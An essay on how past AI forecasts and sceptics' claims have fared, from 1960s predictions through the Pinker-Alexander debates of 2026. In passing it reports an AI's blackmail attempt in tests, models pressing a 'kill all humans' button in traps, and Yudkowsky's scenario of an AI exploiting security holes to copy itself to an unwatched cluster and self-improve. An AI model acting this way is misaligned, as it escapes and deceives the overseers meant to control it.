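Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down many of the early forecasts to read them in context. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in 1994, give or take ten years. People were optimistic partly because they believed chess contained the core of human intelligence, so they took progress at chess as a sign of progress toward intelligence in general.

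Some of the most quoted examples are unreliable. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it, and the same article misnamed Alan Turing as "Ronald". Muehlhauser also defends Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, by pointing out that Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. This defence is weaker, because people would have a comparative advantage in something even if machines did every job better.

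The leading optimists also weren't typical. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The largest group therefore expected it after 2022, a forecast that has held up well.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He concluded that the field had not delivered what its researchers had promised, and blamed much of this on the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program has to search grows so fast that methods that work on toy problems fail on real ones. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Lighthill was right about the methods he reviewed, but his report was a poor guide to the longer run because it couldn't cover methods that nobody had made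 work yet.

Researchers became more careful after that. A collection of published forecasts contains only three forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992. AI boomed again in the 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks that boom was mainly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. AI researchers themselves introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against overselling. So the familiar story that experts have repeatedly promised human-level AI and failed to deliver it relies heavily on one group in one period.

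### What Dreyfus got right

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the optimists at the time, in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. The report described a pattern of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty, which Dreyfus expected to continue. He argued that people understand ambiguous sentences from context and recognise objects by processes they aren't aware of. Programmers could not easily write either ability down as rules. Muehlhauser expected to find the report weak but came to think it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers rarely responded to it, and often misrepresented it when they did.

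Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument showed only that it was impossible for a computer following hand-written rules. Later systems refuted the broader claim. Language models run on digital computers and handle ambiguity and context well, but they learned to do so from data, which is consistent with his narrower claim. He also thought that good chess players "zero in" on promising moves without going through the alternatives one by one, and that programs would struggle because they could only go through alternatives. Deep Blue won largely by doing that, faster than he had allowed for.

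Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more careful. In 1961 he said that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components perform a function together and no single component has a simple job. That is a fair description of a neural network, although today's networks run on ordinary digital chips. Unlike Dreyfus, who left readers to work it out for themselves, Shannon said under what condition his doubts would no longer apply. A reader in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, could therefore have seen that the condition was being met.

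### Always twenty years away

People often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline, which Armstrong reduced to a single date. Of the 62 timeline predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They also found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

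The comparison with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", so Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field, 27% of those from AI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% of those from researchers working specifically on general AI and 47% of those from futurists.

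The sample has other problems. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people interviewed by one blogger. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cut the 95 entries to 65, partly by removing duplicates. In that version, all six forecasts from before 1980 predicted AI in less than the median time of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. People who volunteered a prediction in public tended to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people answering surveys. Someone who judges the field by its public statements will therefore think its researchers expect AI sooner than they do.

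After these corrections, forecasts still cluster around twenty years away, though less strongly. This proves less than the joke implies. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.5% chance of arriving in any given year has a median forecast of about twenty years away. If a year passes and they learn nothing else, their median is still about twenty years away, so repeating the answer is no sign of bad faith. Forecasts made at the same time often differed by fifty years, so most of them had to be badly wrong, which is better evidence that they are unreliable.

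Armstrong and Sotala also explain why AI is so hard to forecast. People can often predict when work will be finished if it needs only money and effort, but not if it needs a new idea. Their example of work that needs a new idea was solving the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought probably wouldn't happen soon.

### Errors in the other direction

People have also underestimated how soon AI would do some things. *Asterisk*'s *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts for individual tasks with when AI systems managed them. AI could write simple Python programs in 2021 and answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert in 2022, though both were forecast for 2026. But the same list includes forecasts that a machine would beat the best human Angry Birds players in 2020 and that a robot would fold laundry as well as people by 2021 or 2022, and neither had happened when *Asterisk* published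 it. Forecasters expected progress on language later than it came, but expected it too early for some games and physical work. A general rule such as "experts overpromise" would therefore have misled anyone who applied it to language. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record, also badly underestimated how soon AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad.

### A scenario from 2021

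*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is the best-known forecast that did well. Kokotajlo wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT, as a story in which each year follows from the one before. He predicted that by 2023 companies would be spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model and earning the money back within about a year. In 2025 the fashion would be to let models run longer before answering instead of making them bigger. In 2026 AI assistants would finally do serious economic work, and hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots. All of these predictions are close to what happened, though chatbots now have more than a billion users.

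In *evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025), a forum user extracted 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 fully correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share judged fully correct fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. These figures are rough, because the grader spent only about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and included predictions as vague as "the hype is building".

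Kokotajlo's wrong predictions were mostly about society and industry. He expected AI propaganda to split the internet into ideological territories, one of them with its own Christian email and payment systems. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had "basically missed this". He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He also thought developers would train AI agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that in late 2022, years earlier than in his story, AI beat people at Diplomacy and the United States restricted chip exports to China.

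Kokotajlo made one of the better forecasts about how people would react to evidence. He predicted that in 2025 researchers would set traps for AI systems and some of the systems would press a "kill all humans" button. Hardly anyone would be shocked, because other tests would give the opposite result and people could find support for any view. The argument over Claude's blackmail attempt has gone much the same way.

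Kokotajlo's success up to 2026 is good evidence that he understands how AI capabilities develop, but much weaker evidence about what powerful AI will do. The part of his 2021 scenario that bears most on existential risk was never published; he later said that his unfinished draft for 2027 had an AI takeover in it. His record on capabilities also needs some caution. People reread the 2021 scenario because it did well, and few others wrote anything as detailed that year, so nobody knows how often such scenarios fail. His next one, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by his own organisation, AI Futures Project, found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

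### Forecasts for 2025

Larger groups of forecasters are less open to the objection that we remember only the people who were right. The research group Epoch AI checked forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025 about where AI would be by the end of that year. Most of the forecasters were early in their careers, half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

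| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The medians were mostly close. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low, partly because respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish scores that made their models look dangerous. Forecasts about the wider world were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The respondents, who were both worried and enthusiastic about AI, also overestimated public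 concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected them later, and the small difference could easily have been chance. So a year of accurate benchmark forecasts gives almost no evidence about whether timelines are short or long. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still doubt that the tests measure much that matters.

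### When a false alarm counts

Bayes' rule can test the inference "they were wrong before, so they are wrong now". Suppose a listener gives some danger a 1% probability, and a good forecaster is twenty times as likely to warn of it if it is real as if it isn't. A warning from that forecaster raises the probability to about 17%. If the forecaster's record shows that they warn just as often when there is no danger, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1%. A long run of false alarms can therefore make a warning worthless, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety, and the listener still has to judge the danger on everything else they know about it.

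Failed forecasts can also count against the theory behind them. Suppose someone in 1957 thought human-level AI was equally likely to be fairly easy, with a 10% chance of arriving each year, or hard, with a 1% chance. After twenty years without it, they should have lowered the probability of "easy" from 50% to about 13%. AI researchers learned roughly this lesson in the 1970s, but it was about building AI from hand-written rules. It applies much less to forecasts that extrapolate the measured progress of trained systems, though it still applies to anyone, optimist or pessimist, who gives a date by intuition.

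Most of the failed AI forecasts weren't warnings. Simon and Minsky looked forward to the machines they predicted, and their mistakes are evidence about when AI will become powerful, not about whether powerful AI would be dangerous. People who dismiss AI risk as one more doomsday prophecy are usually comparing it with a broader class of predictions than AI forecasts. The forum post *Memetic Judo #1* accepts that the failure of every past prediction of human extinction is a valid argument against the next one, but calls it weak, partly because nobody would be left to see such a prediction come true.

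Humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a century if the risk of extinction were 1% each year, and a 99.9% chance if it were 0.001%. Survivors would see the same record of survival in both cases, so the record alone seems insufficient to show which risk they faced, though philosophers disagree about this. In John Leslie's example, a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen can reasonably suspect that they meant to miss, even though he would not have been alive to observe the alternative. By that reasoning, our survival is some evidence that the risk was low.

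Nobody would be left to record human extinction, but survivors can check a prediction of it by looking for near misses, smaller disasters and early stages of the predicted danger. If someone had predicted in 1990 that superintelligence would kill everyone by 2000, anybody could have seen in 2000 that the prediction was wrong, because nothing close to a superintelligence existed.

A warning that people act on can also look like a false alarm afterwards. Will Petillo, who contributed to the same post, cites the hole in the ozone layer, which governments dealt with after scientists warned them. He made his list of examples from memory, and ozone loss was never clearly an extinction threat, but the point is sound. It doesn't explain the failed AI forecasts of the 1960s, because nobody stopped the predicted machines from being built.

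Likewise, people who were right about AI capabilities aren't necessarily right about catastrophe. Williams thinks the record on capabilities favours the people he affectionately calls crazy over many of their critics. He still gives some weight to the general rule that extraordinary things rarely happen, and doubts that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years. The journalist Dylan Matthews admits in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he thought acquaintances were making a bad bet when they devoted their careers to AI. He considers that a serious mistake, but he doesn't think the mistake was failing to adopt their exact view of the dangers.

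## Sceptics during the growth of language models, 2018 to 2026

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has publicly held much the same sceptical view of AI risk since 2018. In that time AI has gone from captioning photographs badly to proving famous theorems. If progress in AI ought to change a sceptic's mind, it should have changed his. He has written enough for readers to check which parts of his case this progress affects.

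### What Pinker argued in 2018

Pinker made his case in the book *Enlightenment Now* and adapted it for Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*. He thought people who fear a robot uprising confuse intelligence with motivation. He argued that people want to dominate their rivals because natural selection is competitive, but engineers could design an AI more like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures so obliging that they barbecue themselves for humans to eat. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* includes his complaint that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

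He also saw intelligence as a collection of gadgets, each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain, and thought people were wrong to treat it as a potion that creatures have in different amounts. He argued that a machine can't get that knowledge just by running faster, because it has to test explanations against the world. He therefore called artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, "barely coherent".

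Pinker also argued that without human cooperation, even an AGI bent on domination would be "an impotent brain in a vat". He quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who pointed out that an AI that designs a faster chip still needs a factory, energy and imported materials to make it.

Pinker called the standard stories about alignment, such as the AI that turns everything into paper clips, "self-refuting". He said they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but can't understand a simple request. He argued that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so engineers wouldn't have to remember to add it.

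Most of this is about what intelligence is or what a machine would want, as was Arthur Samuel's claim in 1960 that machines have no will. Language models have since supported Pinker on one point, because they are good at working out what people mean. Stories about an AI that takes a wish too literally therefore look less plausible than they did in 2018.

But his arguments about goals don't fit together well. If wanting is separate from understanding, an AI could understand a request perfectly without trying to carry it out, just as a con artist understands what his victim wants without trying to provide it. To conclude that AI will be safe, Pinker also has to claim that developers will give it the right goals and test it before they rely on it. He did claim this, comparing AI to other technologies that engineers develop gradually and keep adjusting for safety. The behaviour of AI companies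 is more relevant to this claim than the intelligence of their models.

### The exchange with Scott Aaronson

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson hosted a debate with Pinker on his blog. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains an essay by each of them and a reply by Pinker. Aaronson was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety.

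They were discussing GPT-3, an early language model, and the silly mistakes that two of its critics, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, had got it to make. The blogger Scott Alexander had predicted that each larger model would avoid the mistakes of the one before. "Perhaps, though I doubt it," Pinker wrote, because he thought huge amounts of training text could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. He added that even if larger models did improve in this way, it wouldn't show that they were approaching AGI. He also admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do.

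Pinker now called the concept of general intelligence "meaningless". He suggested defining intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. On that definition, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected "just better and better gadgets" rather than superintelligence.

Aaronson conceded that he had no definition of superintelligence and instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If there were also sped-up copies of other great minds, people would soon have little intellectual work left except to understand and apply the results. If the brain is a kind of computer, such a machine is possible in principle, and the remaining question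 is whether anyone can build one.

Pinker replied that speed helps little when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. For example, if each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of theories to search, a thousandfold increase in speed allows only about ten more units, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. Aaronson correctly answered that this ignored his set-up, because a simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's knack for skipping nearly all the wrong theories.

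Pinker's point about experiments is better. Particle accelerators and clinical trials take time however fast anyone thinks. Suppose a research project is half thinking and half experiments. If the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the whole project goes

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2

times faster. If experiments take up only a tenth of the time, the project goes about ten times faster. So Pinker was right that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not do the same for science. The argument is much weaker for mathematics, which needs few experiments, and mathematics is where AI has had some of its most striking successes. Even a tenfold acceleration of every science would also be enormous.

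### ChatGPT and Mabel

By February 2023 Pinker had tried ChatGPT. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), he said that for 25 years he had begun his introductory course by showing that the best AI lacked common sense. This time he had been "terrified" that his examples would no longer work. But when he asked whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon, ChatGPT answered that nobody had specified whether she was. Pinker concluded that ChatGPT didn't grasp basic facts about the world, such as that dead people stay dead.

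The interviewer asked what would happen if such systems got exponentially better. "I doubt it will improve exponentially, but it will improve," Pinker said. He expected fewer blunders but thought some would always remain. But he changed his mind about how useful the systems were. In June 2022 he had written that no one was using GPT-3 for a legal brief except to show off how well it could fake one. Eight months later he thought a language model might reasonably draft wills and divorce agreements.

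Pinker's checkable claims about AI's abilities and development have a mixed record:

| Claim | Year | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As far as he knew, nobody had a project to build AGI | 2018 | Already wrong, since DeepMind and OpenAI both had that aim |
| Programs are "idiot savants" that rarely cope with new kinds of problem | 2018 | Fair at the time, but wrong about today's language models |
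| Programs will get better, with no sign yet of runaway self-improvement | 2018 | Right about improvement; AI now speeds up AI research, though not explosively |
| Larger models will probably keep making GPT-3's blunders | 2022 | Wrong about the blunders in dispute |
| Chatbots will improve, but probably not exponentially | 2023 | Right about improvement, wrong about the pace on at least one important measure |
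| Machines will probably always beat people at some tasks and not others | 2023 | True so far, but nobody can check "always" yet |

The measure in the fifth row is the length of software tasks that AI models can complete half the time, judged by how long the tasks take skilled people. Williams notes that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. The growth had been exponential for about four years when Pinker doubted it in 2023, though nobody had published the measurement by then. Superforecasters, who forecast much more carefully than people do in interviews, also underestimated some of this progress.

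In March 2023 Pinker complained that people worried about AI start with a few assumptions and then throw in "one dubious assumption after another" (Marginal Revolution, *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). Long chains of assumptions deserve suspicion, but five steps that each have an 80% chance, given the earlier ones, still give the conclusion a 33% chance, about as high as Alexander's estimate of the risk. A sceptic therefore has to show that particular steps are improbable, not just that there are many. Pinker also mentioned that the worried community shared members with the effective altruism movement, which has no bearing on whether any of the steps is true.

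### The letters of 2026

Alexander, a psychiatrist who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, writing that such debates reward clever put-downs and that any bets should be about "verifiable predictions". He called most "doomer scenarios" preposterous, including the one about paper clips. In the first of the letter's four arguments, he objected, as he had in 2018 and 2022, to treating intelligence as a quantity that increases from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He wrote that any intelligent system is good at solving some problems and not others, and that the need for observation and experiment limits what it can know.

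In October, Alexander (2026) answered this argument in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* with a simple extrapolation. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will be more intelligent than people. He then compared Pinker's doubts from 2022 and 2023 with what later models could do. GPT-4 could easily add one trophy to two, which earlier models had failed to do, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

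Alexander's reply to Pinker's forecasts is strong, but it doesn't summarize them fairly. He tells Pinker that he seems to have found further progress implausible at each stage. He quotes Pinker's "I doubt it will improve exponentially" and leaves out "but it will improve". Pinker had also written in 2018 that the programs would "surely get better". Pinker underestimated how much and how quickly AI would improve, which is a smaller mistake than denying that it would improve at all.

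The extrapolation also has a gap, because each model can be better than the last without the series ever passing a given level. Shrinking gains could stop Good's intelligence explosion in the same way. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, and he is right that we have no compelling argument that it will do so just below human ability. But the lack of a good argument for one particular ceiling is only modest evidence against a ceiling anywhere in that region.

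Alexander does better on the question of what intelligence is. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. In the second round of the debate, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker defended *g* as a measure of differences between people but called it irrelevant to AI. He compared it to an overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines may also have better sound systems, he argued, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works, and nobody can extrapolate it to a supervehicle.

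Alexander answers that AI models show a similar pattern. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills. If intelligence were a set of separate gadgets, we would expect much less overlap. Pinker can still argue that general improvement has limits, but "idiot savant" no longer describes the best models well.

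We can learn little from this evidence about what an AI would want. GPT-9 could be far more intelligent than GPT-6 and still not want power over anyone. People who expect catastrophe also treat intelligence and goals as separate questions. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities" separately from the claims that superintelligent AI will probably pursue goals and that the goals will probably be wrong. Alexander's extrapolation supports the claim about a ceiling, but the claims about goals need other evidence, such as how models behave when they have a chance to deceive their users.

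Pinker's treatment of goals also has a gap. The argument that almost any aim gives an AI a reason to seek resources and stay switched on doesn't require what Pinker called, in 2022, an "alpha-male lust for domination". Several forum readers made this complaint in the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, and one recalled that the AI researcher Stuart Russell had once put the argument to Pinker directly. A sceptic can answer the argument by saying that developers will limit what an AI seeks, or that seizing power will rarely be worth the risk to the AI.

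Recent progress does bear on Pinker's claims about power. He described an AI without human cooperation as a "brain in a vat", but people have eagerly given AI models access to computers and the internet. In 2026, as Williams notes, AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Naam was right that a new chip needs a factory, but AI can also improve through better software and research methods. Williams cites an assessment by the research organisation METR that Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. This is the kind of early sign that Pinker said was missing in 2018, though it isn't an intelligence explosion.

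So a sceptic like Pinker should have become somewhat more worried, even if his view of goals is correct. His estimate of the risk should rise in proportion to the probability of superintelligence, though it may stay low enough for him to stand by everything he has said about shmoos.

Pinker's much longer answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), appeared in November. It opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker writes that Alexander puts the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. He says that Alexander has given no dates, but that *AI 2027* gave 2027, then six weeks away, as the most likely year. This is misleading, because the killing in the passage he quotes happens in mid-2030, and 2027 is the year in the scenario when AI becomes more capable than its makers.

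Each man therefore made the other look a little more foolish than he was. They may also disagree less about policy than their tone suggests. In the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points", but points out that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

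### Sceptics who accept rapid progress

Other sceptics rely less on claims about what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call AI a "normal technology" in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean minor. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own and may become superintelligent, a habit they find in both utopian and dystopian visions.

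Electricity shows why a powerful invention can change the economy slowly. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and the work inside them. If AI spreads in the same way, a model that passes every professional exam may change most professions only gradually, and people will have time to find its faults. This view is about how fast institutions change, so a new benchmark record is little evidence against it.

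The comparison is less convincing when AI does the adapting itself. Electric motors didn't redesign factories, but AI agents can rewrite software and help with research, including research on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be hard to defend if organisations began handing important decisions to AI within a few years. It is easier to get evidence about whether this is happening than about the motives of a superintelligence.

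In his November 2026 essay, the philosopher Williams calls this kind of position "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly. They don't dismiss models as fancy autocomplete, confidently predict that progress will soon stall, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. Williams counts Pinker and Narayanan as responsible sceptics. Pinker's doubts in 2022 about larger models would have fitted the description less well.

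What these sceptics doubt is a set of three forecasts that Williams calls the "superintelligence perspective":

- AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, which will greatly speed up progress.
- This will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at almost every cognitive task.
- Those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, without the decades that electricity needed.

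Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments count against the speed and scale of the change each forecast predicts, but not its direction. They may show that AI will improve itself more slowly than people in the field expect, that superintelligence will be more uneven, or that the economy will take longer to change. He also concedes that none of the arguments is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that the other side may be right and governments should take that possibility seriously.

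A sceptic who accepts the direction has given up most of the case against the first step of the argument for AI risk, that AI will become extremely powerful, but hasn't conceded that it will cause a catastrophe. None of the three forecasts says that AI will harm anyone, and many people who believe all three are delighted by them. The dispute about speed then matters mainly to the second step. Slower progress gives researchers more time to work on alignment and gives everyone more warning if something goes wrong, though this helps only if people use the time.

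### When a new objection is honest

Sceptics who once said AI couldn't do something now often say it will take longer or matter less than people think. Critics call this moving the goalposts. In 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos described how scientists routinely do something similar, sometimes with good reason. He distinguished a theory's "hard core" from a "protective belt" of assumptions that its supporters can adjust when a prediction fails.

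In the 1840s, for example, the planet Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws seemed to require. Astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where that planet should be, looked there, and found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. Both proposals protected Newton's theory, and both were honest because astronomers could test them by looking for the planet. Lakatos called a research programme "progressive" when its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of them succeed, and "degenerating" when they only explain away results that are already known.

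The core of Pinker's view is that intelligence is a set of limited mechanisms with no built-in desire for power. His doubts about AGI projects, larger models and exponential improvement belong to the protective belt, so he can give them up and keep the core. But he used AI's failures to support the core, especially the claim that general ability is a fantasy. He has since lost some of that support, so he should hold that part of the view less confidently and say so.

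In his 2022 essay for Aaronson, Pinker himself asked whether critics who kept finding new blunders in new models were moving the goalposts. He answered that Marcus and Davis were testing whether human language works the way GPT-3 does, not making a bet, and that scientists are supposed to devise better tests as they learn more. That is a good answer about human minds, since GPT-3 needed the equivalent of about 10,000 years of continuous speech to learn language, while children get pretty good after three years, and a better chatbot doesn't remove that difference. But it is a poor guide to what machines will be able to do, because a machine doesn't have to work like a human mind to do the same things.

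People sometimes have good reason to stop treating a test as important after a machine passes it. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else, so people who then stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence had learned something. It is suspicious, though, when a sceptic treats a test as important only while machines fail it.

Pinker partly protected himself against that charge by saying in advance that success on the Marcus and Davis examples wouldn't show that AGI was near. But by Bayes' rule, if success would be no evidence for AGI, then failure was no evidence against it. Likewise, if ChatGPT's wrong answer about Mabel showed that it didn't grasp basic facts about life and death, the right answers from later models are evidence that they do.

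In June 2022 Pinker called general intelligence meaningless. In July he said that people could define superintelligence and would recognise it if they saw it, and that by "incoherent" he had meant it was not physically realizable. He compared it to Superman, whom people would recognise but will almost certainly never meet. Pinker denied that this was a "pre-emptive strategy of Moving the True Scottish Goalposts". Aaronson called the July position "a big departure" from what he had understood Pinker to be saying.

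Whether it was a change of mind or a clarification, the July claim that nobody will ever build a superintelligence is better than the earlier claim that the word has no meaning, because a machine could refute it. It also needs more support. Aaronson pointed out that the width of the birth canal and the body's supply of energy limited the size of the human brain, so it would be surprising if the brain were close to the best that physics allows.

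The retreat to speed and scale is harder to judge, because sceptics can keep saying "not yet" indefinitely. Narayanan and Kapoor reduce this problem by expecting AI's economic effects to take decades, which would be clearly wrong if AI were running most of the economy by 2030. Pinker has suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions, and such a bet would help in the same way with his claims about goals. It would have to be about what AI systems do when they have an opportunity to gain power, because another bet on test scores would not test that part of his 2018 case.

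## How people who expect catastrophe have treated evidence

People who want Pinker to bet on verifiable predictions should be willing to make such predictions themselves. The investor Marc Andreessen said on Lex Fridman's podcast that arguments about AI destroying humanity contain no testable hypotheses, and called them speculation rather than science.

The claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone is falsifiable in principle, since it would turn out false if someone built one and people were still alive long afterwards. But this test comes too late to help anyone decide whether to build it, which is why Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory only "functionally" unfalsifiable. The claim that a superintelligence would be safe has the same problem, because only a catastrophe could disprove it.

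### Andreessen and Yudkowsky

Koçak and colleagues traced the disagreement between Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky partly to what counts as testable evidence. They had language models summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI in nearly all of the podcast's first 493 episodes. Two models then separately broke each summary into conclusions and supporting premises, including unstated premises, and a third model settled the final version. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that couldn't both be true. A clash counted as a root disagreement if settling another clash wouldn't also settle it.

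Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not check the models' later judgements about where two speakers disagree.

In the models' analysis, Andreessen and Yudkowsky had two root disagreements: whether the arguments for existential risk have testable content, and whether they contradict themselves. Andreessen thinks the arguments describe an AI clever enough to destroy the world but dim enough to follow a rule blindly. Yudkowsky had described a specific sequence of events on the podcast. He said companies train AI on computers connected to the internet, so a capable enough system could find security holes, copy itself to a cluster that nobody watches closely, and improve itself there.

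A specific story can't always be tested in time, but people can test parts of this one on weaker systems. AI can find security holes, since it found thousands of them in 2026. But finding them on request is little evidence of whether it would use them against its operators' wishes.

The two men also spoke in separate episodes, so Yudkowsky wasn't answering Andreessen. The method has no category for disputes about what counts as good evidence, a limitation the paper acknowledges, so the models classified this one as a dispute about facts. The paper found that pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47, so Pinker's complaint about piling up assumptions applies almost equally to both sides.

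### The olympiad forecasts

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano recorded his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16% (*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, 2022).

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad under the contestants' rules, with no internet or other tools (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Christiano confirmed that the forecast had come true. But its terms had been loose. Christiano had to explain on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he meant an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had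 at one point said the end of 2025.

Neither man expected an AI to win a gold medal, but Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. An AI did win gold, so by Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted their views equally should now trust Yudkowsky's twice as much, or 67% to 33%. If no AI had won, the rule would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano worked out these ratios in advance, but agreed with a commenter that people shouldn't change their views that much, since neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

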